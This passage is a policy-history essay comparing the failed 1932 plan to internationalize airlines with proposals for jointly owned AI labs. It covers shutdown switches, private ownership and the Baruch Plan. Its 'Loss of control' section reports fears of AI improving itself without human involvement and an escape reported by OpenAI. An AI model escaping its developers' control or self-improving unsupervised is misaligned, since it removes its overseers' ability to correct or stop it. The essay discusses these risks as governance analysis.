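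In an AI agreement, part of the guarantee could be technical. The shutdown switches Forethought proposes would give each founder a means of protection from the first day, without needing a vote by a body like the League's Council or an ally's promise to go to war. The switches would protect members against misuse of the project's own data centers but not against a secret national project, so the great powers would still need a way to inspect each other before any of them gave up its own program.

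### Private owners and large revenues

Airlines in 1932 were small and depended on subsidies, so governments could plausibly have handed them over. AI companies have large revenues and private investors, and a government that wanted to internationalize them would have to buy them, force them to sell, or hire them as contractors. Leicht's $25 billion for buyouts would cover firms such as Mistral and Cohere, but not the leading American companies.

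Chesterman considers the division between public and private power more important for AI than the rivalry between East and West. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in one major survey. International organizations are poorly suited to dealing with companies directly. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in 2024, could only encourage the private sector to obey the law. Chesterman also finds no political will to create an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though that would be a much milder step than joint ownership.

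The difference from aviation is smaller in the American case. In 1932 the United States had the largest aviation industry in the world, and private companies ran its domestic airlines. Its government rejected international control that year and again in 1944. By that comparison, the strength of the AI companies makes internationalization less likely than it was at Geneva.

But states have taken over powerful companies before. Chesterman recalls that Britain dissolved the East India Company in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. He thinks governments might do something similar if AI became essential to national security, although he sees no desire for it at present. That would remove the private owners, but it would not make ownership international. A government that had just nationalized its AI industry for security reasons would be unlikely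 to share it.

### Loss of control

At Geneva, the feared harm was always an attack ordered by a government. A bomber could not act against the wishes of everyone who controlled it. Some AI developers now fear losing control of their own systems. According to Landymore, Amodei is particularly concerned about AI that builds more powerful versions of itself without human involvement, and he has called for a "speed limit" on development.

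Joint ownership protects less well against losing control of an AI model than against its use in an attack. If large airliners had belonged to a Union, a government would have had more trouble secretly preparing them for war. But a model that its developers cannot control would be just as uncontrollable in an international laboratory. Joint ownership could help indirectly by removing competitors and giving the laboratory time for safety research, but only if the plan also stops or slows everyone else.

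The risk of losing control of AI gives rivals a common interest that they lacked in 1932. French bombers threatened Germany and protected France, so one country's security came at the expense of the other's. An uncontrolled AI could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. A government that believed this would have a reason to accept limits even if its rival gained some advantage from them.

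The difficulty is getting governments to believe it. Chesterman argued in January 2026 that the historical setting may be the largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons, since everyone in the 1950s knew what had happened at Hiroshima and there was no comparably visceral evidence of harm from AI. The escape that OpenAI has since reported is better evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but it is not comparable to the destruction of a city.

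The Geneva conference suggests that governments can take an untested danger seriously. Nobody had tested the theory that bombing could deliver a "knock-out blow" in 1932, but it frightened British ministers so much that they discussed abolishing their own air force. The same ministers still refused to internationalize airlines, because they doubted that doing so would be safe for Britain.

### The case that 1932 says little about AI

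A skeptic of the comparison could point out that the airline plan failed in circumstances that will not recur. About sixty states were negotiating a single treaty, Germany wanted to escape the terms of a lost war, and Britain and France had empires to police. Aviation was also spread among many countries, whereas today two governments and a handful of companies could make an agreement that covered most frontier AI. Several of those companies are asking for limits, while British aircraft manufacturers and Imperial Airways had an interest in opposing internationalization. The skeptic could add that nobody tried the French plan, so its failure to win votes is not evidence of how well an international owner would have run the airlines.

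Much of this is right. Bargaining is easier with fewer parties, and the history cannot show that an international laboratory would be slow or badly managed. But several of the obstacles outlasted the circumstances of 1932. The airline plan failed again in 1944, when there was no German claim to equality, and the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, even though the technology was different and the United States was offering to share. The leading power refused in 1944 and its main rival refused in 1946, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement that would need both the United States and China.

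Still, three failures are a weak basis for a forecast. The cases are related, since they involved some of the same people and ideas, and anyone who studies failed plans will find reasons for failure. Intelsat did bring a valuable technology under joint ownership, with the United States as a leading member. But its members did not fear that others would use its satellites as weapons, so it is better evidence that states will share a commercial network than that they will share a source of military power.

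The precedent is more useful for examining particular plans than for predicting whether any plan will succeed. France left out the voting rules and the weight limits, and it had no good answer to seizure. Those gaps would have mattered in any decade. An AI treaty that left out its capability limit or its inspectors would have similar gaps, and negotiators would have less time to fill them. After receiving the French memorandum, the conference took ten months to appoint a committee to draw up questions about civil aviation. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. A capability limit negotiated that slowly might be obsolete before anyone signed it.
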